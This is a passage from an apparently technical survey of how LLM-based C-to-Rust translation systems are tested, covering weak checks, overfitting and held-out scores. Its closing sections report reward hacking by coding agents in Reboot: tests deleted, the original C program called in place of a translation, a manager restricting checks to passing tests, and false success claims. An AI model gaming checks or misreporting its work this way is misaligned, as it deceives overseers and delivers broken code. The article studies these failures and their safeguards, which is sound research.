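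In C2SaferRust's `tail`, the comparison itself was adequate. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but the rewritten version prints the last three lines. The C code stores the choice between bytes and lines in a global variable. The rewrite stores it in a new local variable that the rest of the program never reads, so the program uses its default, lines.

C2SaferRust's tests can detect the `tail` defect. When Hassnain re-ran the 27 tests that its loop selects across the seven utilities, the released code failed two, one of them because of this defect. Yet the log records the rewrite as passing. The released program may differ from the one the loop tested, or the tests may have run differently at the time. In either case, stricter comparison would not have helped, because the problem is a mismatch between the logged result and the released code.

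### Tests that never call the faulty function

In *His2Trans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) guide the model with examples from earlier C-to-Rust migrations. They report that their translations of eight small open-source libraries pass all the tests. One of the libraries, buffer, manages growable strings. Its function `buffer_append_n` takes a string and a length, and should append only that many characters. Given "hello" and a length of 1, the C version appends "h", but the Rust version appends the whole word.

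The Rust translation ignores the length parameter, which it names `_len` with a leading underscore that suppresses the compiler's unused-parameter warning. The project's own test for the function fails on the released Rust, but His2Trans does not run that test. It runs 14 tests of its own, none of which calls `buffer_append_n`. Wang and colleagues say that their tests come either from the original project or from a separate evaluation harness, but the results table does not show that the 100% for buffer leaves out a test that the translation would have failed.

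Wang and colleagues' own experiments show how little such tests can check. Two other translators, c2rust and the coding agent Claude Code, also scored 100% on all eight libraries. But Wang and colleagues point out that in one library, a hash table with a single test, Claude Code's version also hashes bytes past the end of a string, while the C code stops at the end.

They also describe an unfinished version of their own translation of a different module, in which a list function was only a placeholder that crashes when called. This version passed all four of the module's tests. They use the case to argue that the pass rate does not reflect improvements from their final refinement stage, but the case also shows that the pass rate does not reflect some defects.

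C2SaferRust's tests leave even more code unexecuted. According to Nitin and colleagues' figures for the seven utilities, the tests run 314 of 1,210 functions, or 26%. The loop works through the whole program, so for the remaining functions it can accept almost any rewrite that compiles. Some of those functions may be shared helper code that the utilities never use, where a mistake would do no harm. The percentage therefore doesn't show how much of the untested code is wrong.

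### Who weakened the checks

The weaknesses in the comparisons came from the people who built or assembled the checks. No evidence shows that a model introduced any of them to get a pass. RustMap's check includes a recovery tool, which would be a reasonable debugging aid for finding out whether the compressed data is sound when the start of the file is not. The problem was counting the salvaged result as a success. His2Trans replaced buffer's tests with its own, while C2SaferRust used tests for coreutils, the collection that includes `head` and `tail`, to judge rewrites of the code.

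Models write some of the checking code in SACTOR, because the more natural Rust from its later step needs a harness to convert data to and from C types. The defective translations Hassnain found come from the earlier step, which needs no such harness. VERT generates its harnesses automatically, so a mistake in the generator can affect many programs. This differs from cases in which a coding agent changes the tests it is supposed to pass.

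### Why feedback cannot repair what the check ignores

Even an unintentional mistake in a check limits what a repair loop can fix. Let C(x) and R(x) be everything that the C and the Rust produce on an input x, and let g select the part that the check compares, such as the exit code or the contents that a recovery tool salvages. The model receives a counterexample only if g(C(x)) ≠ g(R(x)). An error that never changes the selected part produces no counterexample on any input, so more inputs and more attempts will not expose it.

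When a test fails, SACTOR normally reruns the program and logs what the translated function received and returned. The model gets this log and has up to six attempts to produce a working translation. For Holdem-Odds, the test's output included a failure message with the information the model needed, but the exit code was 0, so the message would not have triggered a rerun or been passed to the model.

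When tests compare too little, the loop's other goals can lead the model to change the program's behavior without being caught. C2SaferRust prompts the model to write safer Rust, and c2rust translates C's global variables into a form that Rust allows only in `unsafe` code. Replacing a global variable with a local one, as the `tail` rewrite did, can therefore improve the program's safety score on the system's own measures while breaking the program. There is no evidence that the model made the change for this reason. But Hassnain found nine defects in three of the utilities and confirmed that the rule-based translation they started from agreed with the C, so the model's rewrites introduced all nine. This does not prove overfitting, because the model may have made the errors before it received any feedback.

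A weak check also makes it hard to measure whether feedback works. Yang and colleagues tested VERT on 520 C programs and found that adding counterexamples to the prompts raised the number that passed bounded verification from 29 to 193, but raised the number that passed bolero only from 195 to 209. They conclude that counterexamples bring the largest improvement in verified translations. It is unclear whether these experiments used the released harness, in which execution never reaches the assertion that compares outputs. If they did, Kani cannot have given the model counterexamples showing where its outputs were wrong. Until someone repeats the experiment with a working comparison, the increase to 193 is weak evidence that the translations improved.

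## Repair driven by a fuzzer and by recorded outputs: FLOURINE and AdaTrans

FLOURINE and AdaTrans both compare a translation's full output, so their repair loops can show the model any difference that the test inputs expose. FLOURINE runs the original program and the Rust translation on generated inputs and returns counterexamples to the model. AdaTrans repairs the translation against a few recorded outputs and applies a larger fuzzing test only after repair ends. AdaTrans therefore reports a score on inputs from outside the repair loop, which FLOURINE does not.

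### What FLOURINE shows the model

Eniser and colleagues tested FLOURINE on 408 code samples from seven open-source projects. Only 112 are in C, taken from an audio library and a sound card emulator. The rest are in Go, which FLOURINE also translates. The fuzzer generates an input for the Rust program, converts it to JSON, and passes it to the original program. It compares the final state of both programs, including global variables, and FLOURINE accepts the translation if five minutes of fuzzing reveal no difference. The inputs reach 97% of the lines on average.

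If the fuzzer does find a difference, one of four strategies produces the next prompt:

- **Restart** discards the Rust and repeats the original prompt.
- **Hinted Restart** also discards the Rust, but adds examples to the prompt, some on which the two programs agreed and some on which they differed.
- **BaseRepair** shows the model its faulty Rust with counterexamples and asks for changes that produce the expected outputs.
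- **CAPR**, short for conversational repair, starts in the same way but keeps up to three failed translations in the conversation.

Hinted Restart and BaseRepair put four examples in each prompt. The counterexamples in a prompt all follow the same path through the Rust code, so they probably come from the same bug. Each experiment allows up to five attempts.

### Asking again worked better than repairing

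Eniser and colleagues ran five models with each strategy on every sample, three times. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 47.3%. The best strategy raised success by a relative 7 to 21% over the first drafts, so a 21% gain on a starting rate of 40% would give 48.4%. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Eniser and colleagues used a partly different set of models and reported an absolute gain of 6 to 8 percentage points for the best models.

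Restart and Hinted Restart consistently did better than the two strategies that showed the model a counterexample and asked for a repair. In the first version of the paper, plain Restart, which simply asks again, was the most reliable of the four. Eniser and colleagues suggest that the counterexamples may confuse the model because they are often large data structures filled with random values, which people also find hard to interpret. Two earlier studies of program repair found counterexamples helpful, and the first version of the paper suggests that this was because their inputs came from tests written by people.

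However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the counterexamples. BaseRepair and CAPR include both counterexamples and the faulty Rust code in the prompt. Hinted Restart, which includes counterexamples but not the faulty code, did better than either. The faulty code may have been the problem, perhaps because it led the model to make small edits to a design that needed replacing. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of the same information.

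Plain Restart gives the model no test results to fit, so its translations can overfit only through selection among drafts.

### What a single fuzzer leaves unknown

FLOURINE's success rate is the share of samples for which a translation passed the same fuzzer that drove the repair. The true share of correct translations could be higher, because in 52.6% of the failures the fuzzer could not convert the program's data types and so could not determine whether the Rust was correct. Another 40.3% of the failures ended with a counterexample, and 7.0% never compiled.

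The true share could also be lower, because some translations may have passed with defects that the fuzzer missed. Retrying can make this more common even if the model sees no feedback. Suppose a loop translates 100 easy programs and 100 hard ones. Each draft of an easy program has a 60% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that the fuzzer misses. For a hard program, the chances are 5% and 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

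| | Programs that pass | Wrong programs among them | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft each | 69 | 4 | 6% |
| Up to five independent drafts each | about 130 | about 12 | 9% |

The fuzzer is equally good in both rows. The share of passes that are wrong rises because hard programs make up 10% of the passes after one draft and 23% after five, and a hard program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

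Repairing from counterexamples adds the risk of a narrow fix, like the one for the year 1900 in the calendar example. BaseRepair shows the model only four examples at a time, but FLOURINE partly protects against narrow fixes by fuzzing each new candidate for up to five minutes. A translation that handled only those four examples would probably fail this fuzzing. Eniser and colleagues do not report how the accepted translations performed on inputs from a separate run, so it is unclear how many contain narrow fixes.

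### FLOURINE's released files

Hassnain later tested 286 files that FLOURINE's developers had released as successes, using inputs that don't appear among the examples in FLOURINE's logs. Of these files, 101 are functions that take plain numbers, and Hassnain ran each on up to 2,000 inputs. The other 185 are short functions that access the fields of a data structure.

Six of the 286 files are defective, and FLOURINE's own log records that the fuzzer rejected all six because they differed from the C. Each of the six is the first draft from an experiment, which the developers released in place of the draft that the fuzzer later accepted. The same mix-up affects 20 of the 286 files, so the fault lay in which files the developers released, not in the check.

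One of the defective functions should pack four bytes into a single 32-bit number by shifting each byte to its own position. The Rust version shifts the bytes while they are still 8-bit values, so a shift by 8, 16 or 24 places has no effect and the function adds the four bytes. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C version returns 775,475,992 and the Rust version returns 337.

In two other functions, the C computes `(1 << len) - 1`, which gives a number whose last `len` bits are all ones. The Rust computes `(1 >> len) - 1`, which shifts in the wrong direction. For a `len` of 0, both versions give 0. For a `len` of 1 or more, the Rust panics (stops with an error) because it subtracts 1 from 0 in an unsigned type. A test that used only a `len` of 0 would execute this line and show no difference, so line coverage of 97% does not rule out such defects. FLOURINE's fuzzer tried enough values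 to catch this one.

Hassnain found no defect in the 266 files that the fuzzer had accepted. This is the re-test's best evidence that a loop that compares complete results on many generated inputs can produce reliable translations. For the functions on plain numbers, the re-test's harness caught 88% of 632 planted bugs, so it would probably have found more defects if they had been common.

The evidence covers a narrow range of code, though. Nearly two thirds of the files only access fields. Because the study had 112 C samples, many of the 286 files must be translations of the same functions by different models or strategies. The result is therefore weak evidence about FLOURINE's longest samples, which reach almost 600 lines.

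FLOURINE's fuzzer may also have been too strict. It rejected 14 released files in which Hassnain counted no defect. Hassnain's harness may have missed some real differences, but FLOURINE's fuzzer also counts differences on ranges whose minimum exceeds their maximum, which Hassnain treats as invalid input. If a repair loop returns such cases as counterexamples, the model is pushed to match behaviour that no correct caller depends on.

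### A later study of feedback loops

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025), from Bosch and the University of Magdeburg, uses a similar loop to measure how much feedback helps. The study covers 50 C files containing 76 functions. Thirty files are internal automotive code, ten come from the C projects that FLOURINE used, and ten are solutions to competitive programming problems. The system checks each translation with the Rust compiler, then with a linter, which looks for suspicious or unidiomatic code, and finally with a fuzzer. If a step fails, the model receives the errors or the counterexample and tries again, for up to five attempts in total.

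The main experiment ran GPT-4o mini 20 times on every file. The results are given as pass@5, the estimated chance that at least one of five runs succeeds on a file:

| Attempts allowed per run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Rust compiles | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The Rust passes all checks, including the fuzzer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Almost all of the gain came from the first round of feedback. Weiss and colleagues conclude that after this round, money is often better spent on a new run than on another repair. This agrees with FLOURINE's result for Restart, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

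Compiler feedback may explain much of the gain. The first round raised the compilation score by 0.10 and the final score by 0.09, and a program that does not compile cannot reach the fuzzer. Weiss and colleagues do not report the effects of compiler, linter and fuzzer feedback separately, so the gain does not show that the model learned from counterexamples.

They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft that users can run themselves. On a single attempt without feedback, GPT-4o mini did about 50% better than Phi-4, but with feedback the difference shrank to 13%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, started with higher success rates but also gained most from the first round, which improved results by about 20% for every model tested.

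The study also tested 51 ways of changing the C code before translation without altering its behaviour, such as renaming variables, adding typos to comments and replacing `for` loops with `while` loops. Most had little effect on GPT-4o mini's success rate, and one that moved blocks of code into new functions lowered it. But translating many variants of a file and keeping any result that passed raised pass@5 by up to 9%, because different variants succeeded on different files.

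In all these experiments, a translation counted as a success if the fuzzer found no counterexample within a fixed time. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove equivalence, but consider it a strong indication for functions this small. The rule matters most for the variants, because each extra translation is another chance for a wrong program to pass. The published scores would rise equally whether or not the additional passes were correct. Outsiders cannot check this by repeating Hassnain's kind of re-test on the full benchmark, because most of its files are internal and cannot be released.

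### AdaTrans: a few examples in the loop, fuzzing afterwards

A separate test after the repair loop can reveal some of the wrong programs that passed the tests within it. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to Rust translations of 104 C solutions to puzzles from LeetCode, a website for programming practice and contests. GPT-4o mini wrote each translation and had up to 20 rounds to repair it, with feedback from the compiler and from two or three example tests per puzzle.

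For each type of error, AdaTrans chooses a repair prompt and a temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. It uses a low temperature for syntax errors, so that the model makes small corrections, and a high one for wrong outputs, to encourage a different approach. If the same type of error occurs more than three times in a row, the system discards the draft and translates the C code again.

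These restarts seem to help here too. AdaTrans solved 84.6% of the puzzles in one run with them and 67.3% in one run without them. The comparison probably overstates their effect, because the 84.6% run was the best of three with the standard settings, and those three averaged 81.1%.

Once the loop ends, a second test checks the translation. For each puzzle, Liu and colleagues wrote a script that generates between 10 and 200 inputs, usually 100, and recorded the C program's output for each. A puzzle counts as solved only if the Rust program produces the same output for every input. The rule-based translator c2rust produced compilable Rust for 100 of the puzzles, and all 100 programs passed. This suggests that the test rarely rejects faithful translations, so a translation that fails is probably wrong.

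In one run that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, 97 of the 104 translations (93.3%) passed the example tests used inside the loop, and 88 of those (84.6% of the total) also passed the fuzzing test outside it. They attribute the nine fuzzing failures to overfitting to the small set of examples. They expect that more examples in the loop would reduce the number, but did not try this.

Under-testing could produce the same gap, because two or three examples are an easier test than 100 generated inputs that include extreme values. In the run Liu and colleagues examined, 25 puzzles passed the examples on the first draft. Liu and colleagues do not say whether any of the nine failures were among those 25, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from feedback.

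The loop improved results on inputs it had not run. Liu and colleagues tested a reduced version that stops as soon as the Rust compiles. It used no example tests, specialized prompts or changes in temperature, and solved 46.8% of the puzzles on the fuzzing test. A version with the example tests and specialized prompts, but a constant temperature and no restarts, solved 69.2%. The specialized prompts account for an unknown part of the difference. Still, most programs that AdaTrans repaired against two or three examples also worked on the generated inputs, so feedback from a few tests does not usually lead to code that handles only those tests.

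The paper contradicts itself about whether the loop used fuzzing. The method section describes the loop as running a fuzzing suite, but the results section says that feedback came only from the examples. If the loop had run the same inputs as the final test, that test would not be held out. The results fit the second account better, because nine programs passed the loop's tests and then failed the fuzzing test.

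### When the recorded answers contradict the C

A recorded output can also differ from what the C program prints. Hassnain re-tested the 100 AdaTrans translations that compile and found seven puzzles for which the C program does not reproduce the recorded outputs used in the repair loop. Nine of the 100 translations are defective, and three of those nine match the recorded outputs instead of the C program's.

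These three programs are probably the clearest published sign of translated code fitted to its tests. When the expected output matches the C program's output, a pass doesn't show whether the model followed the source or worked towards the expected output. When the two outputs differ, a faithful translation would fail the example and go back to the model for repair, even though it did what the C does. Repair would continue until the Rust departed from the C or the rounds ran out.

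These three disagree with the C on inputs from the repair loop itself, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. They fit incorrect recorded answers, and more inputs with answers from the same source would not help. Running the C on every example before the repair begins would reveal where the recorded answers differ from its output.

Three programs are too few to show how often this happens. They make up 3% of the translations in the re-test, but the effect could be visible only in the seven puzzles whose recorded answers conflict with the C programs' output. In the other 93, the two agree, so similar fitting would go undetected. Even if the seven are treated as a random sample, three out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Hassnain does not explain what happened in the other four.

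Feedback may not have caused all three cases either. The model could have produced the recorded behaviour in its first draft, for example by writing a standard solution for that type of puzzle. The puzzles appeared after the model's training data ended, so it is unlikely to have memorized them, but that data may have included similar ones. The re-test includes no first drafts, so it cannot rule this out.

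AdaTrans's final test caught most of the defective programs. The test takes its expected outputs from the C code, and AdaTrans counts only one of the nine as solved, so the test rejected at least two of the three that follow the recorded answers. On those puzzles, the loop rewarded a departure from the C code that the final test then counted as an error.

The one defective program that AdaTrans accepted panics when n is 1. The fuzzing test never sets n to 1, although Liu and colleagues wrote each script by hand for its puzzle and intended the inputs to include minimum and maximum sizes. The final check under-tested the program, just as Syzygy's million random tests omitted the empty input, and the defect could have been present since the first draft. There may be other such defects, since Hassnain's harness for AdaTrans caught at least 75% of 410 planted bugs but not all of them.

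## Six interpreters translated by Reboot, scored on tests the system never saw

Reboot, which appeared in June 2026, translates whole programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. By comparison, AdaTrans translated solutions to programming puzzles, and FLOURINE's longest samples have fewer than 600 lines. Reboot's developers withheld a second set of tests from the system. All six of its translations pass every test the system used, but only 62% to 92% of the tests it never saw. Reboot is one of the six systems in Hassnain's survey with held-out results, but it is not among the eleven that Hassnain re-tested, so the scores come only from its developers.

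### From a minimal program to a full interpreter

The six programs are interpreters, which read a program written in another language and carry out its instructions. A test for an interpreter is a small program and its expected output. Interpreters often run code from untrusted sources, which makes memory errors in them dangerous. They are also hard to test thoroughly, because any program in the language is a possible input.

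Reboot starts from the C program and a test suite, and works in three phases:

1. Agents read the C, list the features of the language it interprets, and arrange them in 19 to 25 levels, from a minimal program up to the full one.
2. Starting from the full program, agents remove features from the C one level at a time, and cut or simplify the tests to match. This leaves a series of smaller C programs, each of which still runs.
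3. Agents translate the smallest C program into Rust, then extend the Rust level by level until it has all the features of the original. At each level, the Rust must pass all of that level's tests before work on the next one begins.

The developers call this method feature reduction. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the plan has 20 levels. At the lowest level, the program can do little more than print text. Later levels add variables, loops, functions and regular expressions, and the last adds dates and the JSON data format.

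Each agent is a copy of Claude Code running Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent writes the Rust, another runs the tests and looks for cheating, and a third reviews the code and rejects any `unsafe` block. A manager agent chooses which agent works next. If the agents get stuck, the system asks a person for instructions. One of the developers filled this role. Each translation took between 28 and 90 hours and cost between $463 and $1,782 in model fees.

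The developer stepped in 29 times across the six programs, sometimes because an agent wanted to stop early. At one level of wren, an interpreter for a small scripting language, the Rust translation passed 484 of 526 tests. The agent estimated that fixing the remaining failures would take 10 to 17 days and asked whether the result was good enough, but the developer insisted that every test pass.

According to the developers, checking each level separately keeps faults at one level from spreading to the next. This holds only for faults that the level's tests expose. As in Syzygy, later work builds on code containing any mistakes the tests miss, although Reboot's agents may restructure that code when they add features.

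### Scores on the provided and the validation tests

Reboot uses the provided tests. Some of the programs came with good test suites. For the others, the developers added tests until each suite ran at least 70% of the lines of C code.

One developer spent 10 to 20 hours on each program's suite of held-out tests, which the developers call validation tests. The developer studied the program's features, wrote about ten test programs by hand, expanded them into a full suite with a coding agent's help, and ran the tests on the original C to confirm the expected outputs. The developers finished the suites before they looked at any translation and ran them on the Rust only after the whole process had ended, so the results could not influence the code. By contrast, Shetty and colleagues used failures among their million random inputs to repair Syzygy's translation.

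| Program | Language it interprets | Lines of C | Provided tests passed | Validation tests passed | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 | 91.78% |
| awk | AWK, for text processing | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 | 78.82% |
| gnu-bc | bc, for calculations | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 | 78.57% |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 | 74.77% |
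| picoc | a subset of C | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 | 69.50% |
| pocketpy | a subset of Python | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 | 61.58% |

Together, the translations fail 276 of the 1,096 validation tests, or about one in four. The number of defects could be higher or lower, because one defect can cause many tests to fail and several defects can affect the same test.

Programs with more provided tests generally scored higher on validation. Wren has the most tests and the highest score, pocketpy has the fewest and the lowest, and only gnu-bc falls out of this order. Line coverage predicts the scores less well. The provided suites for wren and mujs both run 88% of the C's lines, yet their validation scores are 17 points apart, and awk has the second-highest score with the lowest coverage, 74%. Six programs are too few to establish a pattern, especially as they differ in size and in how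 much each test file contains. A small suite both misses more defects in a first draft and is easier to satisfy with narrow fixes, so the pattern would not show which of these lowered the scores.

### Two translations of mujs that pass the same 187 tests

To measure what feature reduction contributes, the developers also had the agents translate the full programs directly. The model, the agents' roles and almost all the instructions stayed the same. For mujs, this produced a second Rust interpreter that also passes all 187 provided tests.

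The developers then ran both interpreters on the 2009-standard version of Test262, the official conformance suite for JavaScript. The original mujs passes 9,853 of the suite's about 11,725 tests. The developers scored the translations only on the tests it passes, because a faithful translation should fail wherever the C fails.

| Translation of mujs | Provided tests | Validation tests | Conformance tests that the C passes |
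|---|---|---|---|
| With feature reduction | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.77%) | 8,268 of 9,853 (83.91%) |
| Without feature reduction | 187 of 187 | 143 of 218 (65.6%) | 3,538 of 9,853 (35.91%) |

The loop could not distinguish these two programs using the 187 provided tests, and a user who saw only those results would have no reason to prefer either one. But one program passes 4,730 more conformance tests than the other, a difference of 48 percentage points.

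Harder tests could explain the gap between provided and validation scores, but they cannot explain the large difference between these two translations, which come from the same C code and were scored on the same conformance tests. Less effort cannot explain it either, because the direct translation ran for 52.6 hours and needed 12 interventions, compared with 44.8 hours and four interventions for the version with feature reduction.

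A second pair of translations gave almost the same difference. The developers had put 20 known security flaws back into mujs to see how many would survive in safe Rust, and they translated this variant both with and without feature reduction. Both translations again passed all 187 provided tests, but on the conformance tests the one with feature reduction scored 76.67% and the one without it scored 28.77%. The two pairs give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Scores for the same method differ by about seven points between the original mujs and the variant, far less than the 48 points between methods. Part of the seven points may come from the reinserted flaws, because the developers chose the 9,853 conformance tests by running the original mujs rather than the variant.

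A difference of 4,730 tests does not necessarily mean thousands of separate mistakes. The direct translation of mujs failed every validation and conformance test until the developers made what they describe as minor fixes to the test harness. The variant translated with feature reduction also needed such fixes for the conformance tests. If small changes to the harness can raise a score from zero to 3,538, a few basic faults in the Rust could account for a large share of the remaining failures. The 48-point difference measures how differently the two programs behave on this suite, which may test some parts of JavaScript hundreds of times and others hardly at all.

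The same two programs differ by only nine points on the validation tests. The developers suggest that most of these tests may be easy enough for both versions to pass, because they put much less effort into them than a full conformance suite takes. A held-out suite can therefore miss most of a difference that a more thorough one detects, and the validation scores in the first table may also overstate how well the translations work.

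### The other five programs

Feature reduction also raised the validation scores of the other programs:

| Program | With feature reduction | Without | Provided tests passed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 91.78% | 85.6% | 851 of 851 |
| awk | 78.82% | 71.9% | 279 of 279 |
| gnu-bc | 78.57% | 67.5% | 133 of 134 |
| picoc | 69.50% | 49.0% | 152 of 154 |
| pocketpy | 61.58% | 14.8% and 48.8% (two unfinished attempts) | 11 and 50 of 83 |

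Among the finished programs, the two translations differ most on picoc. The direct translation fails only two more provided tests than the other version, but 41 more validation tests. Both awk translations pass all 279 provided tests, but the direct one takes about thirty times as long to run them, which comparing outputs does not reveal. Two attempts at a direct translation of pocketpy, the largest program, produced no working version, and agents tried to get around the checks in both.

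Each score comes from a single run, because the developers considered repeats too expensive. If feature reduction made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 32 chance that the version using it came out ahead on all five programs where both versions finished. Some benefit is therefore likely, but its size for any one program is uncertain.

The reason for the benefit is less clear. The developers believe that smaller steps let the agents handle each detail more carefully. The benefit might instead come from extra tests. The agents simplify some of the provided tests to suit the smaller programs, so a translation built up in levels has to pass these simpler versions before it reaches the final suite. A smaller test program might reveal an error that a large one hides. The developers could separate the two explanations by giving the direct translation all the simplified tests that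 still apply to the full program.

### Why the gap is not a measure of overfitting

For pocketpy, the provided score exceeds the validation score by 38 points. Overfitting or a difference between the two suites could produce this gap. A different person produced the validation tests by a different method, and they may be harder or concentrate on other features. Even the provided suites with the best coverage leave 12% of the C lines unexecuted. If a validation test reaches one of those lines and reveals a mistake from the first draft, the failure is due to under-testing, not feedback. Smith and colleagues had the same problem with their two suites for student programs.

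*SpecBench* (2026) shows how the choice of tests can build such a difference into a benchmark. It measures coding agents that develop software from a specification. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping data individually, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The benchmark defines the "reward hacking gap" as the difference between the two pass rates. But an agent that never saw a test could also write a database that handles each operation alone and fails when a query combines them, so the gap includes the extra difficulty of combining features.

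The mujs comparison does not isolate overfitting either. Both versions face the same conformance tests and went through repeated rounds of feedback, but the experiment varied the method of translation. The final scores fit two explanations. The direct version may have lacked large parts of JavaScript from its first draft onwards, in areas the 187 tests didn't cover. It may also have lost general behaviour as the agents patched it to pass one test after another.

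Some of the failures may not be translation errors. The developers took the expected outputs from the C programs, but they do not describe a check for undefined behaviour like Hassnain's. An output could also depend on something that a correct translation may change, such as a memory address. The developers also ran the rule-based translator c2rust on all six programs, and for four of them its Rust passes every provided test. Running the validation tests on that Rust as well would show how often a faithful translation fails them. Liu and colleagues ran this control for AdaTrans.

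### Measurements that would separate the two

Held-out scores from before and after the feedback would help most. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* reports such scores for repairs to Python projects. Models wrote patches for 449 reported problems and generated a test for each. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's own tests, which the model had not seen. The study's repair loop had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused these failures.

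The loop then worked on the other 220 patches and got 22 of them to pass, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. This raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. The newly passing patches failed the hidden tests much more often than those that had passed before the loop, but their problems were probably harder, since the model's first patch had failed. Two other patches are clearer evidence of harm, because they solved their problems before the loop began and no longer did afterwards.

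Reboot's developers could look for the same effect without paying for new translations, because the system saves a copy of the code after every agent's turn. They could run both suites on the saved versions, starting with the first one that is meant to have every feature, since earlier versions would fail tests for features that the agents had not yet added. Let P₀ and V₀ be the shares of provided and validation tests that this first version passes, and P₁ and V₁ the shares for the final one. The gap grows during repair by

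(P₁ − V₁) − (P₀ − V₀).

The second bracket removes most of the initial difference in difficulty, but it cannot remove all of it, because scores on harder tests may rise more slowly even when every repair is general. The agents can also read the provided tests before they write any Rust, so some fitting may occur before the first score. The strongest evidence of overfitting would be a validation score that falls while the provided score rises, or individual validation tests that pass in an early version and fail in a later one.

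The two unfinished attempts at pocketpy give a rough idea of what such a record might look like. The first passed 13% of the provided tests and 15% of the validation tests, the second passed 60% and 49%, and the finished translation passed 100% and 62%. From the first attempt to the second, the provided score rose by 47 points and the validation score by 34. From the second attempt to the finished translation, the provided score rose by 40 points but the validation score by only 13. However, these are three separate runs, one of which used a different method, so they cannot show that later repairs generalized less well than earlier ones.

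A random split would address the difference between the suites more directly. Before the planning phase, the developers would divide one suite at random and hide half of it from every agent, including those that plan the levels and simplify the tests. A draft written without seeing either half should score equally well on both, apart from chance. If the final translation passes all of the visible half and 85% of the hidden half, the 15-point gap comes from fitting the code to the visible tests. Scoring the saved versions on the hidden half would show whether the repairs helped, hurt or made no difference there.

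Rerunning all six programs with split test suites would cost about $5,800 at the original prices, and each translation would have only half as many tests to guide it. Scores from small suites would also be imprecise. If a translation would pass about 80% of hidden tests in the long run, its score on half of wren's suite would usually fall within four points of 80%, but its score on half of pocketpy's 83 tests could be off by 12 points. Suites also often contain near-copies of the same test. If copies fall on both sides of the split, the translation will seem to generalize better than it does, so it would be safer to keep related tests on the same side.

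## When agents go around the tests instead of fixing the translation

A translation can overfit to its tests even when every edit is an honest attempt at a fix. Coding agents sometimes also get a pass without doing the work, for example by storing the expected answers or removing tests that fail. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward (here, a passing test) without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), who developed Reboot, describe three cases from C-to-Rust translation in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. A translator agent ran the original C program instead of replacing it, a validator agent removed 21 tests, and a manager agent asked for checks of only the tests that already passed.

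### Reboot's safeguards

In Reboot, the validator agent runs the tests and looks for signs of cheating, such as hardcoded return values or skipped tests. The code reviewer double-checks the validator's results. A conventional program outside the agents' reach rejects any step the manager proposes out of order. Validation must come before code review, review must come before the final clean-up, and no work may follow the clean-up. The system also keeps its logs where the agents cannot alter them.

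While agents remove features from the C, the system measures how much of the remaining code is covered by the tests. A large drop in coverage suggests that an agent deleted tests for features that are still there, or left unused code behind. In wren, coverage fell by about 11% after an agent removed 125 tests. The developer who supervised the runs told the agent to restore them and justify each removal separately.

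Other checks caught problems without a person. In the picoc translation, the translator was claiming to have finished when the validator detected that the test runner had left out a test. Some false claims were easy to spot from the test counts. In the awk translation, for example, an agent reported success with 134 of 191 tests passing.

Across the six main translations, the manager asked for outside help 125 times. Another agent answered 96 of these requests, and the other 29 reached the developer. Wang and colleagues classify six of those 29 as agent misbehaviour. In five of these, agents stalled, did too little or ignored instructions, and the sixth is the case of the removed tests.

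### Three ways around the check

At each level of a translation, the validator has to make the Rust tests match the C program's tests for that level. Partway through translating mujs, the JavaScript interpreter, it instead removed 21 Rust tests on the grounds that they needed features the Rust code did not yet have. The translator could have used those failing tests to work out which features to add. The manager could not correct the validator, so the developer overruled it and had the task repeated.

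The validator openly stated its reason, so it may have misunderstood its task rather than been trying to get an easy pass. Either way, the agent responsible for catching skipped tests would have weakened the check.

The other two cases come from pocketpy, the Python interpreter, when the developers had agents translate it in one piece instead of feature by feature. The translator first produced a program that called the original C program to do the work. Something in the system caught this, although Wang and colleagues do not say which agent noticed or how. The manager then directed a real translation, but later judged the task too complex and declared failure, an option no manager used in any other run.

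The developers removed the option and tried again. This time the manager stopped following its instructions and told the validator and the code reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. When agents translate a program in one piece, Reboot repeats the whole process with a new manager as a check, but the new manager did the same. The resulting Rust passes 50 of the 83 provided tests, so running the full suite once would have shown that the work was unfinished.

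The fixed order of steps failed as a safeguard here because the controlling program could check that validation came before review, but not which tests the validation covered. A rule that compared the list of tests run with the full list would have exposed the manager's change, and probably the validator's removals as well. Reboot's design assumed that the translator might make false claims but that the manager would be reliable, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption did not hold. They suggest that managers stay reliable when each task is small, which would be another reason to translate feature by feature. In the mujs case, however, the validator removed the tests during a feature-by-feature translation.

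### How often agents cheat in other coding work

Three benchmarks measure similar conduct outside translation. They define it so differently that their results do not belong on one scale:

| Benchmark | Task | Models | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
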